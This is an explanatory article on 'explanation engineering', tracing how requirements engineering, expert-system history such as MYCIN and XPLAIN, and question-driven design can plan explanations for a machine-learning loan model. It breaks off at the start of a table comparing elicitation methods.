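# Explanation Engineering: Planning Explainability into the Machine-Learning Workflow

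## What explanation engineering is and where the proposal comes from

Explanation engineering means planning how to specify, design, build and test the explanations that a machine-learning system provides. Teams treat these explanations as part of the product and must define and check them, as they do the system's speed or security. Gomes, Liu and two colleagues (2023), all at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the name in *A Survey of Explainable AI*. They modelled it on "requirements engineering", the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do. By then, software engineers had been pursuing much the same idea for several years, mostly under the name "explainability engineering".

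### A loan model and the people around it

Machine learning produces a program by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. The work follows a fairly regular sequence, called the machine-learning workflow. For example, a bank that wants a model for approving personal loans first collects data on past applications, including each applicant's income, existing debts, time in their current job and repayment history, and whether they later repaid or defaulted. Much of the repayment history comes from a credit reference agency, an outside company that keeps records on borrowers. Developers then turn the raw data into features, the quantities that the model receives as input. One such feature is the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. The developers choose a type of model, which may be anything from a short list of rules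 to a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and train it, meaning that an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the past cases. They test the trained model on applications that were not used in training. Finally, the bank deploys the model on new applications and monitors it, since the economy and the applicants change.

The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and a separate rule turns the estimate into a decision. For example, the bank might refuse anyone whose estimate exceeds 10 per cent, so it would refuse an applicant with an estimate of 14 per cent. The applicant will want to know why, and whether anything can be done about it. The loan officer has to judge how far to rely on the estimate. The developer is looking for mistakes in the model, and the regulator wants to know whether the bank is lending lawfully.

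Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, worked out a scenario with a credit rating agency in which a bank's automated system rejects a credit card application. Such systems often decide within seconds and with no human involved, and the rejected applicant has a legal right to an explanation.

### What counts as an explanation

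An explanation is information given to a person or group, the addressee, so that they understand a stated aspect of a system, such as one decision or its general logic. A system is explainable when a given audience, in a given context, can come to understand a given aspect of it through explanations. Huynh and colleagues' own definition adds that, where necessary, an explanation should also enable the recipient to act, for example by contesting the decision.

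The bank's trained model does not supply this by itself. A developer with full access can read every number in it, recompute the 14 per cent by hand, and still have nothing useful to tell the applicant. Gomes and colleagues call this observing a model, which they distinguish from explaining it, and note that observation is more useful for some models than for others. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights show roughly how much each input counts, while the weights of a neural network show very little.

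Their intermediate case is the decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. They argue that a person can see the whole tree without seeing which inputs push the outcome up or down. This is not quite consistent with their later description of a tree of moderate depth as inherently explainable, though both statements can hold for the same tree. An applicant can follow the few questions that led to one refusal, but a regulator can't tell from the diagram how much income matters across all applicants.

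The same dependence on the addressee appears in much simpler software. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, imagine a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because it has received a traffic message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the log is too low-level and verbose for an average driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident gives the same relevant information and may be enough to explain the route to the driver.

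Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops techniques for getting this kind of information out of machine-learning systems. Developers can apply post-model techniques to an existing model, but they have to decide on pre-model techniques before or during training. Most XAI work focuses on how a model's inputs relate to its prediction, and Huynh and colleagues object that the model is usually only one part of a longer process. In the loan example, the refusal might result from a wrong entry in the credit agency's files or from the bank's choice of 10 per cent as the limit, and analysing only the model would not reveal either cause.

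Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, collected competing definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" and found that many researchers use the terms interchangeably. They use "interpretability" for grasping the link between input and output, and "explainability" for understanding a model's inner workings. Gomes and colleagues prefer an older definition, under which an AI is explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a particular audience. Their definition suits an engineering discipline better because it covers people such as a bank applicant who needs to know why they were rejected but has no interest in the model's inner workings.

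### What requirements engineering contributes

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, negotiating, writing down and checking what a system must do and how well. SWEBOK's *Chapter 1*, the requirements chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, reports wide agreement among researchers and practitioners that projects are "critically vulnerable" when teams do this work poorly. Sources divide the work differently. SWEBOK names elicitation, analysis, specification and validation, with requirements management continuing throughout the product's life, while EBSCO's *Requirements engineering (RE)* lists seven stages, including negotiation. Four of these activities matter most for what follows.

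Elicitation means finding out what people need. Engineers interview loan officers, watch them work or show them a prototype, because just asking what the system should do rarely brings out everything. Negotiation deals with needs that conflict or cost too much. For example, the sales department may want an answer while the customer is still on the page, but the risk department may want time for another check. Specification means writing down what the parties have agreed, ideally in a form precise enough to test. Validation means checking whether the requirements, and later the finished system, match what people need, whereas verification means checking the system against the written specification. A bank might verify that its software answers within two seconds, as specified, and then learn in validation that the loan officers would gladly have waited longer for a more reliable answer.

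Requirements come in two broad kinds. A functional requirement states something the system must do, such as calculate a probability of default from an application. A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as speed, security or reliability. Researchers have mostly classed explainability as non-functional, although *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) notes that it is hard to specify precisely in practice. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* argues that it can also be a functional requirement.

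The loan example suggests why both views have adherents. "The system must print the main reasons on every refusal letter" describes a function, which a tester can confirm by looking at some letters. "Applicants must be able to understand why the bank refused them" describes a quality, and letters that meet the first requirement could still fail this one. A team that writes only the functional requirement can test it more easily but may well end up with explanations that applicants don't understand.

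### The 2023 proposal and its six stages

The preprint by Gomes and colleagues is mainly a survey. It discusses what an explanation is, sorts the popular XAI methods into a taxonomy and reviews their use in finance, autonomous driving, healthcare and manufacturing. The proposal comes in the last section before the conclusion and grows out of a difficulty that the survey makes plain. There are many methods, they suit different models and audiences, and the choice open to a team changes as the project advances. The authors conclude that developers need a formal framework for building explainability into the usual machine-learning workflow, and they offer one in six stages:

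1. Analysis: the team identifies the audiences, lists what each needs from an explanation as "design goals", and pairs the goals with ways of measuring them.
2. Negotiation: the team settles conflicts among these goals and with the goals for the model itself, drops the unrealistic ones and decides how much to explain to each audience.
3. Knowledge extraction: the team decides which parts of the system need explaining, selects a model and an XAI technique, and collects the information that explanations will draw on.
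4. Explanation formulation: the team combines that information, adds outside knowledge where the system's own is insufficient, and gives the result a format and content that suit each audience.
5. Interface design: the team decides how and when an explanation reaches people, for instance on request, as a pop-up prompt or as a standing note beside the output.
6. Evaluation: the team measures the explanations against the design goals and uses the results to revise its techniques or the goals themselves.

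Although the stages are numbered, the team returns to an earlier one if the evaluation results are poor, and it can add or remove goals throughout the project. The third stage connects the process to the rest of the machine-learning workflow. If the bank has not yet built its model, the developers can compare combinations of model type and explanation technique and pick the one that works best.

The analogy with requirements engineering holds well for the first two stages and reasonably well for the last. The stages in between are design and construction, which software engineers would normally treat as separate from requirements engineering. No stage is called specification, but the list of design goals with their metrics serves as one. Some of the paper's goals for end users, such as "trust" and "curiosity", are much vaguer than a software engineer would accept as a finished requirement.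 The paper describes its questions for each stage as a minimal set and a starting point.

The six stages come from a review of earlier XAI work, and the preprint illustrates them with short examples, such as self-driving cars and house-price prediction. It does not report a trial of the process.

### Parallel work and the name that prevailed

The preprint cites none of the requirements-engineering research on explainability, which was about four years old by then. People who started from XAI methods and people who started from software practice both ended up asking for a planned process. They seem to have reached similar conclusions separately, which is modest evidence for the underlying idea.

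On the software side, an early statement came from Köhl, Baum and colleagues in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), a paper for the main international conference on requirements engineering. They observed that there was still no systematic way to ensure "explainability by design", and that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean. They examined how engineers might elicit, specify and verify explainability, and sketched the approach for a hypothetical hiring system. Their long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying that a system is explainable, a much more ambitious goal than any in the 2023 preprint.

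From 2021 to 2023, a small research community met at a workshop on requirements engineering for explainable systems, and in 2022 several of its members published a research roadmap for "explainability engineering". They had gathered open questions from different disciplines at an earlier workshop, and they argued that methods from requirements and software engineering could add much to a field that made little systematic use of them. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) identified six core activities, from defining a vision through stakeholder and trade-off analysis to evaluation. The Carnegie Mellon proposal, which appeared a year later, has much the same structure. Also in 2022, Habiba and colleagues proposed a five-step framework in which the requirements engineer mediates between users and machine-learning engineers.

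Huynh and colleagues modelled Explainability-by-Design on "Privacy by Design", the principle that engineers should build privacy into a system from the outset, which major data-protection laws have adopted. Under Explainability-by-Design, organisations build in the capacity to explain decisions, so that nobody has to reconstruct how a decision was made after a customer complains. The methodology has three phases: domain experts analyse which explanations the law and the business require, data engineers build them, and the people concerned validate the result. The engineering phase relies on provenance records, which log the data, people and processing steps that produced a decision. In the loan example, such a record would show which credit agency report the bank used.

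Other researchers have widened the scope or shifted the emphasis. Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, calls for "holistic explainability engineering" that covers a whole system and not only its AI component. Her example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has skipped a room. A faulty sensor may have spoiled its map, or a cable in the doorway may have blocked it, and the owner needs to know which, whether or not the cause lies in the AI component. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, describe "explanation design", organised around who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it.

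Of all these names, "explanation engineering" has caught on least. As of 2026, only the Carnegie Mellon preprint and copies of it seem to use it as the name of a discipline. "Explainability engineering" became the established term, and in 2024 the workshop series changed its name to the International Workshop on Explainability Engineering (Droste, Klös and colleagues, 2024, *International Workshop on Explainability Engineering (ExEn)*). The two terms differ slightly in meaning. Engineers build explanations, and a system becomes explainable if those explanations work. The definition of explanation engineering given at the outset covers research under either name.

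Researchers can also accept the name without industry adopting the method. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study with practitioners at Daimler Truck, uses the term "explainability engineering" and reports a preliminary finding that current requirements practice still handles explainability ad hoc from one phase to the next. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, who are adding roles and activities for explainability to an existing software development process, likewise find that requirements engineering lacks a systematic way to carry explainability through the development lifecycle. Köhl and colleagues described much the same gap in 2019.

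## Why plan explanations before the model is built

Gomes and colleagues make the case for early planning in a few sentences. Poor planning, they warn, could greatly reduce the quality of a system's explanations or make some of them impossible. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Different addressees need different explanations.
2. Each kind of explanation needs particular data, model properties or records.
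3. A team cannot obtain some of these once it has trained the model.
4. Therefore a team that leaves explanation until the end will explain less well, or will be unable to give some explanations at all.

Gomes and colleagues support the claim about addressees with the example of a model that screens X-rays for cancer. An engineer would want to see which regions of the image the model responds to at each layer. An oncologist would want it to point out the dense clumps of cells that a specialist looks for, and a patient might be satisfied to see that the model and human experts label the X-rays the same way. The claim is plausible but empirical, and only studies of real engineers, doctors and patients could confirm it.

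Some explanations logically require certain information. A bank can't tell an applicant which entry in her credit report counted against her if it didn't keep the report. Other requirements depend on the technique, since some methods need access to a model's internal numbers and others need only its outputs.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some ingredients of an explanation become unobtainable. That claim is also empirical, and whether it holds can change as tools improve. For some ingredients it is too strong. If the bank's features turn out to be unreadable, the developers can build new ones and retrain the model, though this takes extra work. But if they left self-employed applicants out of the training data and nobody wrote down why, retraining won't recover the reason. The claim is literally true of lost records of what people did and thought, but most other ingredients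 can still be obtained by redoing work.

The conclusion also depends on the team being able to tell early on which explanations people will want, an assumption the list leaves out.

### MYCIN's missing reasons

Researchers encountered the problem of lost reasons in expert systems, programs in which engineers write down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reviews this history for the US defence research agency's programme on explainable AI. *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that the lessons of early tutoring programs, some of which grew out of expert systems, are directly relevant to current work.

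MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. One of its rules covered patients with bacterial meningitis who were taking steroids. If only circumstantial evidence was available, the rule suggested three kinds of bacteria and gave a number for the strength of the evidence for each. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could settle it. It then looked for rules that could settle their conditions, and so on, until it needed information from the physician.

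When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY in reply. MYCIN then displayed the rule that needed the information and the conclusion it would help to reach. A second WHY moved one step further up the chain. These explanations accurately described what the program was doing. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the developers also used the explanation system every day to refine their medical models.

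William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, later built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He and his colleagues had expected rules taken from experts to make good teaching material, but *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that they did not. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule mentions neither fact. MYCIN could apply the rule without them because those steps are the same for every child. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls that in his first months on the project he knew what all the words in this rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct.

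A student who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. MYCIN had no way to conclude that discoloured teeth are the lesser harm if the infection might kill the child.

The rules also hid the experts' strategy. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, so that the program wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. Nothing marked this age condition as a filter rather than medical evidence. Elsewhere, the order of the rules had no medical meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. A student who wanted to know why it had asked about alcohol before steroids could have received the answer that one rule had a lower number, which was accurate but explained no medical reasoning.

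Clancey's group spent many hours consulting the people who had written the rules, and reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which represented the strategy separately. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively, so keeping notes from the start might have captured less than one would hope. Some of the reasons could still be recovered, though. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection, such as the organism's entry into the body. Recovering the reasons was possible largely because the rule authors were still around and the medicine was well understood.

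### XPLAIN and the record of design

William Swartout ran into a similar problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Digitalis is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made the drug more dangerous, such as low potassium or high calcium in the blood.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reports informal trials from the spring of 1979, in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. Some wanted to know how it had calculated a figure. Others asked why its advice was sensible, for instance why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Others did not understand the program's questions.

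The advisor produced explanations by translating its code, and a log of the steps it had run, into English. This was enough to answer questions about method. But when a user asked why it needed the calcium level, it reported only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, one of the checks involved in beginning therapy. The medical reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The programmer had used this fact to write the code, but the code did not record it and ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

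In XPLAIN, which Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes in full, the computer wrote the advisor and stored the reasoning behind it. An automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller goals until each was a simple operation. It drew on two bodies of knowledge:

- The domain model held facts about causes. For example, low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation.
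- The domain principles held general methods. One of them, for anticipating toxicity, was to look for any finding that can cause a dangerous change that the drug can also cause, and to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding.

The programmer matched this principle against the domain model, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It saved the tree of goals, along with the principle and facts behind each branch. When a physician asked why the finished program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN found the branch that had produced the question and stated the goal, the causal facts and what the program would do about the dose. If the physician then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

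Building the system this way also exposed a mistake in the old advisor, a benefit of planning that doesn't depend on the eventual user. The old advisor had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema didn't meet the conditions for combining several sensitivities, so the developers went back to the medical literature. They found that it slows the excretion of the drug and belonged in a different part of the program.

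Swartout rebuilt major portions of the advisor. To support the claim that the new explanations are better, he prints them next to the old ones. XPLAIN did not help users who misunderstood a term.

### What carries over to learned models

The two cases are good evidence that a program can perform well without containing the reasons for what it does, and that those reasons are hard to recover later. But people designed these programs rule by rule, and machine learning changes the situation.

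Whoever wrote the tetracycline rule had a reason for it. In a bank's neural network, however, the training algorithm sets the weights to fit past cases, so even the most careful team could not document a reason for the value of any individual weight. XPLAIN could derive each step from stated medical facts, but ordinary training has no equivalent. Even MYCIN's simpler explanations depended on rules that a person could read.

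The precedent applies much better to the decisions people make around the model. In the loan example, staff choose which past applications to train on, what counts as a default, which features to build and where to set the limit for refusal. They have reasons for these choices, but the system will run even if nobody records them. If a regulator asks two years later why the limit is 10 per cent and not 12, staff can answer only if somebody wrote the reason down or remembers it.

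Clancey also distinguished rules that rest on a well-understood mechanism from rules that rest on a correlation nobody can yet explain. The patterns a loan model learns are usually correlations. If the model counts a short time in the current job against an applicant, a team that wants to explain why this should lead to default must arrange to get that knowledge from outside the model.

By 1993 Clancey had also become more cautious about recorded reasons. He had originally treated a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now described it as a design rationale, which should explain the previous version's shortcomings in light of how people had used it. A note on the 10 per cent limit would show what the bank's staff were thinking, but not that they were right.

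### The comparison with Privacy by Design

Huynh and colleagues take their model from Privacy by Design instead of from medicine. Privacy by Design grew out of 1990s work on privacy-enhancing technologies, and they adapt six of its seven principles. An organisation should prepare explanations before anyone asks for one and make every decision explainable by default. It should build the capability into the system's design, apply it to all information flows for as long as the data exist, and let outsiders audit the explanations. The explanations should also help users understand a decision and act on it. The seventh privacy principle, that privacy need not come at the expense of a system's other functions, has no direct counterpart. That seems wise, since explanations can make a system less accurate or slower.

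The analogy with privacy works best for information that passes through a system once. A company can't undo a leak of personal data by fixing its software, and a bank that didn't log which credit report it used can't create the log afterwards. The analogy works less well for storage. Protecting privacy generally means keeping less data, whereas explainability by default means keeping records on every applicant because some may ask for an explanation. A bank that follows both principles has to decide how much to log and when to delete it.

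Privacy by Design also has legal force that Explainability-by-Design lacks, although the EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. But legal adoption is weak evidence that a method produces better systems. The comparison makes a sensible recommendation easier to understand, but evidence for the recommendation has to come from elsewhere.

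### How far requirements engineering is a good model

Swartout's trials show that the analogy holds for elicitation. When the advisor asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, one user wasn't sure whether "stable" included kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before. A developer reading the code would probably not have noticed the ambiguity.

Explainability can conflict with predictive power, just as goals conflict in ordinary software. A data scientist in finance interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said that his team often constrains its models so that it can explain them, and that customers usually accept the loss of predictive power. It is better to know whether customers want that trade before choosing the model.

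A standard argument for requirements engineering is that late changes take more work than early ones, and NEOMYCIN is consistent with this. But it is a single case, and nobody measured how much work it would have taken to record the reasons while writing the rules.

The analogy is imperfect because developers don't specify a learned model's behaviour in advance. Vogelsang and Borg cite an earlier survey in which practitioners rated requirements engineering the hardest part of building such systems. The usual sequence of agreeing on requirements at the start and inspecting the product at the end doesn't work, because nobody can say beforehand how accurate the model will be.

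This difficulty is greater for explanations, because before training nobody knows what there will be to explain. Gomes and colleagues describe a hiring model that favoured men. Removing gender from the inputs didn't help, because the model used other inputs that hinted at gender and rejected graduates of women's colleges. No team would have thought to write a requirement about women's colleges, but a team could have required a list of the inputs that most influenced rejections and a check on whether any of them stood in for gender.

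An early requirement can set out who must understand what, and in which form, without fixing the content of the explanation. For example, a team can require that every refusal letter name the main factors in words that applicants recognise, even before it knows what those factors will be. This requirement has to come early because it affects the choice of features.

Software engineers had already questioned whether a specification must be complete before construction begins. Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982) that the two must overlap. In XPLAIN, for example, the choice of a principle for anticipating toxicity determined which facts about the patient the program had to check. The unpredictability of learned models is therefore a much less serious problem for a team that expects to revise its explanations than for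 one that wants to settle them all at the outset.

### Objections to planning early

Many systems may need no explanations, in which case planning them is a waste. Bunt and colleagues found through interviews and a diary study that users of services such as YouTube, Amazon and Facebook rarely wanted any, as Chazette and Schneider (2020) report in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement: Challenges and Recommendations*. Gomes and colleagues themselves accept that most users want an explanation only when something has gone wrong. Unwanted explanations can also do harm. Chazette and Schneider conclude from their own survey of 107 software users that explanations can improve a system or, if developers design them badly, make it worse.

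This is a good argument against explaining everything, but a weaker one against asking early whether explanations are needed, because "no explanation needed" is an acceptable answer that takes little effort to reach. Some demand for explanations is easy to foresee. In Huynh and colleagues' second scenario, over a million parents in the UK apply for school places each year, and disappointed families contact the local authorities after the national offer day. The authorities know when the questions will come and roughly what they will be, but not which families will ask, so they need records for every family.

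Another objection is that early requirements are guesses. Swartout found out what users wanted to know by watching them use a working program, and a team with nothing to show may plan for the wrong questions. This is largely correct, and it is a reason not to plan in detail. A team will often learn more from a prototype than from another meeting. But some wrong guesses are harder to fix than others. If the bank logs the credit report behind each decision and nobody asks about it, it has wasted some storage and taken on some privacy risk, whereas if a court asks for a report it didn't log, it has no way to produce it. Uncertainty about future questions is therefore a reason to decide early about anything that would otherwise be lost for good, and to leave wording and layout until users have something to react to.

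The most serious objection is that later tools may explain models that today's tools cannot. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a bank that already uses an excellent fraud-detection model. They say the bank should try to explain that model instead of starting again and hoping to match its performance.

In 1983, Swartout considered whether a tool could analyse a finished program and work out the principles behind it, so that developers could write programs without planning for explanation. He argued that the tool would need as much medical knowledge as his XPLAIN system had, and that its analysis would be ambiguous because the same code can follow from different reasons. Once that knowledge had been assembled, he thought, it would be easier to generate the program from it than to analyse a finished one.

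Part of this reply is now out of date, because a current language model can explain why young children shouldn't take tetracycline without anyone building a domain model for it. But the ambiguity remains. A language model can offer a convincing reason for a 10 per cent limit on default risk, but the bank's staff may have had a different one, which no textbook contains. Huynh and colleagues decided against generative AI for their explanations because a legally required explanation must be precise and generative models sometimes produce false statements. Better models will reduce that risk, but they can't recover the bank's reason if nobody recorded it.

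Better tools will therefore make planning less necessary for explanations of the model itself, which the bank still has and can examine again. They will help little with questions about data the bank has deleted or decisions it never wrote down.

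## Finding out who needs which explanation and writing it as a requirement

Before a bank can decide which records to keep and which features to build, it needs to know who will ask about its loan decisions, what they will want to understand and in what circumstances. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) contains a definition that works well as a form to fill in.

### Six variables

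Chazette and her co-authors drew on a literature review and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists to define explainability. Under their definition, a system is explainable in a given aspect, to a given addressee, in a given context, if and only if some explainer can enable the addressee to understand that aspect in that context by giving a body of information. Their review found nine kinds of aspect, including the system as a whole, a single decision, the system's accuracy and what it knows about the user. The context covers the task and the surroundings, such as how much time the person has and how much is at stake.

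For two of the people in the loan example, a bank might fill in the variables like this:

| Variable | Refused applicant | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | The whole lending process, including the credit agency's report and the 10 per cent limit | The trained model and the code that prepares its inputs |
| Aspect (X) | Why the bank refused this application | Which inputs raise or lower the estimates, and where the model makes mistakes |
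| Addressee (A) | Someone with no training in lending or statistics | A member of the team that maintains the model |
| Context (C) | Reading a letter at home, with nobody to ask | Investigating a complaint at work, with several hours and full access to the data |
| Explainer (E) | The letter, with a loan officer available by phone | Analysis software and the model's documentation |
| Information (I) | The main reasons in everyday words, and how to correct a wrong entry | Each input's share in an estimate, error rates for different groups, records of the training data |

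The applicant's "system" is larger than the developer's because the cause of a refusal may lie outside the model.

The explainer can be a person rather than software. Chazette and colleagues describe a diagnostic system whose findings mean nothing to a patient until a physician interprets them. Their definition allows the physician to be the explainer, although they concentrate on systems that explain themselves directly. A bank has to decide whether a person or the system will explain refusals, because the choice affects what it must test. If loan officers explain refusals by phone, they have to understand the model's output and be able to pass it on. If applicants get only the letter, the bank must try it out on applicants.

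*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) places a shorter version of the definition above all its other requirements. This version keeps the system, the aspect, the context and a target group, but leaves out the explainer and the information. The division is useful for early planning because the four remaining variables describe the need, and a team can often settle them before it has a model. The explainer and the information are part of the solution and can usually wait.

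The definition still doesn't specify how many members of a group have to understand, or how well, which a tester would need to know. It also doesn't require the information to be true. A team would do better to write truthfulness down as a separate requirement, even though one could argue that nobody really understands a decision from a false account.

### Audiences, goals and measures

Gomes and colleagues suggest five audiences for the analysis stage, the first of their six: end users, system developers, researchers and domain experts, government regulators, and the insurers or financers who have to judge the system's risks.

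They use "end users" to mean the people who receive the system's decisions. In a bank, this could cover both the loan officer who reads the estimate and the applicant whose loan depends on it, and the two need quite different explanations. Chazette and colleagues use an older classification that fits the loan example better because it separates users from affected parties. It also lists developers, deployers and regulators.

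The goals in the next table come from the preprint. The interpretations and measures are illustrative.

| Audience | Goal | What it might mean at the bank | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Transparency | She knows why the bank refused her | She picks the actual reasons from a list after reading the letter |
| Loan officer | Trust | He relies on good estimates and questions bad ones | How often he overrides wrong estimates, compared with correct ones |
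| Developer | Debugging | She can locate a fault | Time she needs to find a fault that a colleague has planted |
| Regulator | Accountability | An examiner can tell who or what caused an error | Share of sampled refusals that the examiner can trace to their cause |

Each goal had to become much narrower to be measurable. For trust, the preprint suggests counting active users and assessing how far they rely on the system. But applicants don't choose the bank's model, so usage figures don't measure their trust. A loan officer who accepted every estimate would score well on reliance but do the job badly.

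The preprint's tables also give no measure for six of its nineteen goals, including detecting bias and letting users ask follow-up questions. Another goal, "bias mitigation", means that the system's decisions are not biased. That is a requirement on the model, since an explanation can expose bias but can't remove it.

People within one audience can also need different explanations. In *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025) studied 40 German dairy farmers and sorted them into five personas, invented users who each represent a group with similar needs. A bank's loan applicants might vary as much. A first-time borrower may need to know what a credit report is, while a self-employed accountant may want the exact figures.

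Some of what people want to know has little to do with the model. *Peeking Outside the Black-Box* (Droste, Deters et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of explainability requirement: those about the model and its outputs, privacy, how to operate the system, and the terms of the field. A loan applicant may ask who can see her bank statements, where to upload a payslip, or what "debt-to-income ratio" means. The bank can answer these questions without XAI techniques, but a team that starts from the techniques may never think of them.

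### Starting from questions

Few applicants could name the "aspect" they want the bank to explain, but most could ask a question about it. This is the idea behind the XAI Question Bank, a collection of about fifty questions that people might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, developed it at IBM. The questions fall into nine main categories, which would look something like this for the loan model:

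- How: How does the model assess applications in general?
- Why: Why did it give me an estimate of 14 per cent?
- Why not: Why didn't I get an estimate below the limit?
- What if: What would the estimate be if I paid off my credit card?
- How to be that: What would have to change for the estimate to fall below 10 per cent?
- How to still be this: How far could my income drop before the bank refused me?
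- Input: Which past applications did the bank use for training?
- Output: What does the estimate mean, and what does the bank do with it?
- Performance: How often is the model wrong?

Liao, Gruen and Miller started a question bank by identifying the questions that each available XAI method could answer. They took several categories from earlier research on software that responds to its surroundings, and added others to cover what XAI methods could do or what people might need to know about the training data and accuracy. They then added questions that came up in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM.

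A year later, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a design process around such questions. It has four steps:

1. Designers ask future users what they would want to know about the system, why they would ask and what a good answer would look like.
2. They group similar questions, choose the most important groups and summarise the users' reasons as requirements for the design.
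3. Designers and AI engineers match each chosen group to techniques that could answer it.
4. They build a first design, check it against the users' requirements and revise it.

A guide helps match users' questions to types of explanation. For a "why" question, it suggests showing the features that mattered most, a rule that the case satisfies, or similar cases with the same outcome. For "how to be that", it suggests showing changes that would alter the prediction. Questions about data and performance mostly call for good documentation and accuracy figures. The guide also gives designers and engineers something to discuss, since designers often don't know what the techniques can do and engineers may not know what users want.

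The main trial took place in 2020 with a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions, between 3 and 12 from each person. It then prioritised four topics: why the system had made a prediction (raised by all nine), how to reduce the risk (six), the training data (five) and performance (four).

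The reasons behind the questions were at least as useful as the questions themselves. One requirement was that the system should help users choose the most actionable next step for a patient. The first design answered the question "how to be that" by listing the risk factors whose removal would lower the prediction most. But the list included mood disorders and past emergency visits, which can't be undone. One participant had already warned that advice must be feasible, since she couldn't be "calling everyone born in July". The engineers therefore excluded factors that can't be changed, and the team linked the rest to practical help, such as programmes for quitting for "Smoking".

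A bank could easily make the same mistake by telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been ten years older. If the team records why she wants an explanation, it has a reason to reject that answer before she sees it.

The hospital team had chosen a neural network for its accuracy by the time anyone asked users what they wanted to know, so only post-model techniques were available. The case supports asking users, but it can't show how their answers might have changed the choice of model. Liao and colleagues worked on the project themselves, alongside several XAI researchers. They withheld the final system and the last round of user research for commercial reasons, so there is no published result on whether the explanations helped.

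The team set its priorities by counting questions, which is quick but risky. In the loan example, few applicants may think to ask whether the agency's file contains a mistake, but for those whose file does, that answer matters most.

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested how complete the question bank is. They watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image search system for about 25 minutes each, and compared what the historians wanted to know with the questions in the bank. Eleven questions were missing, including what a particular button did, which museum a picture came from, whether the system learned from their searches and who was responsible for the system. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is.

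This was a single system with a small, specialised group of users, but the gaps are roughly what one would expect from a list that started with what XAI methods can do. A rejected applicant might well want to know who is responsible before she asks about the model. The bank is a good checklist once a team has let people ask their own questions, but it is a poor substitute for that step.

### The trouble with asking people

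*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known problems with asking people what they want explained. The first is hypothetical bias, which means that people may misjudge what they would want in a situation they are only imagining. The second is the "why-not mentality". Users tend to say yes when asked if they would like an explanation because they see no disadvantage, but later the explanations clutter the screen or slow them down. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by detecting the need for an explanation from biometric data, but these signals aren't yet reliable.

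Participants may not agree on what an "explanation" is. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* reports that people at Daimler Truck had no shared understanding of the term.

Obaidi and colleagues compared interviews, focus groups and an online survey about the same personnel management software at a large German IT consulting company. They held 18 interviews and two focus groups of six people. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers. Some participants saw a taxonomy of explanation needs (a list of categories with examples) from the start, while others first named their needs freely and saw it afterwards.

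| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
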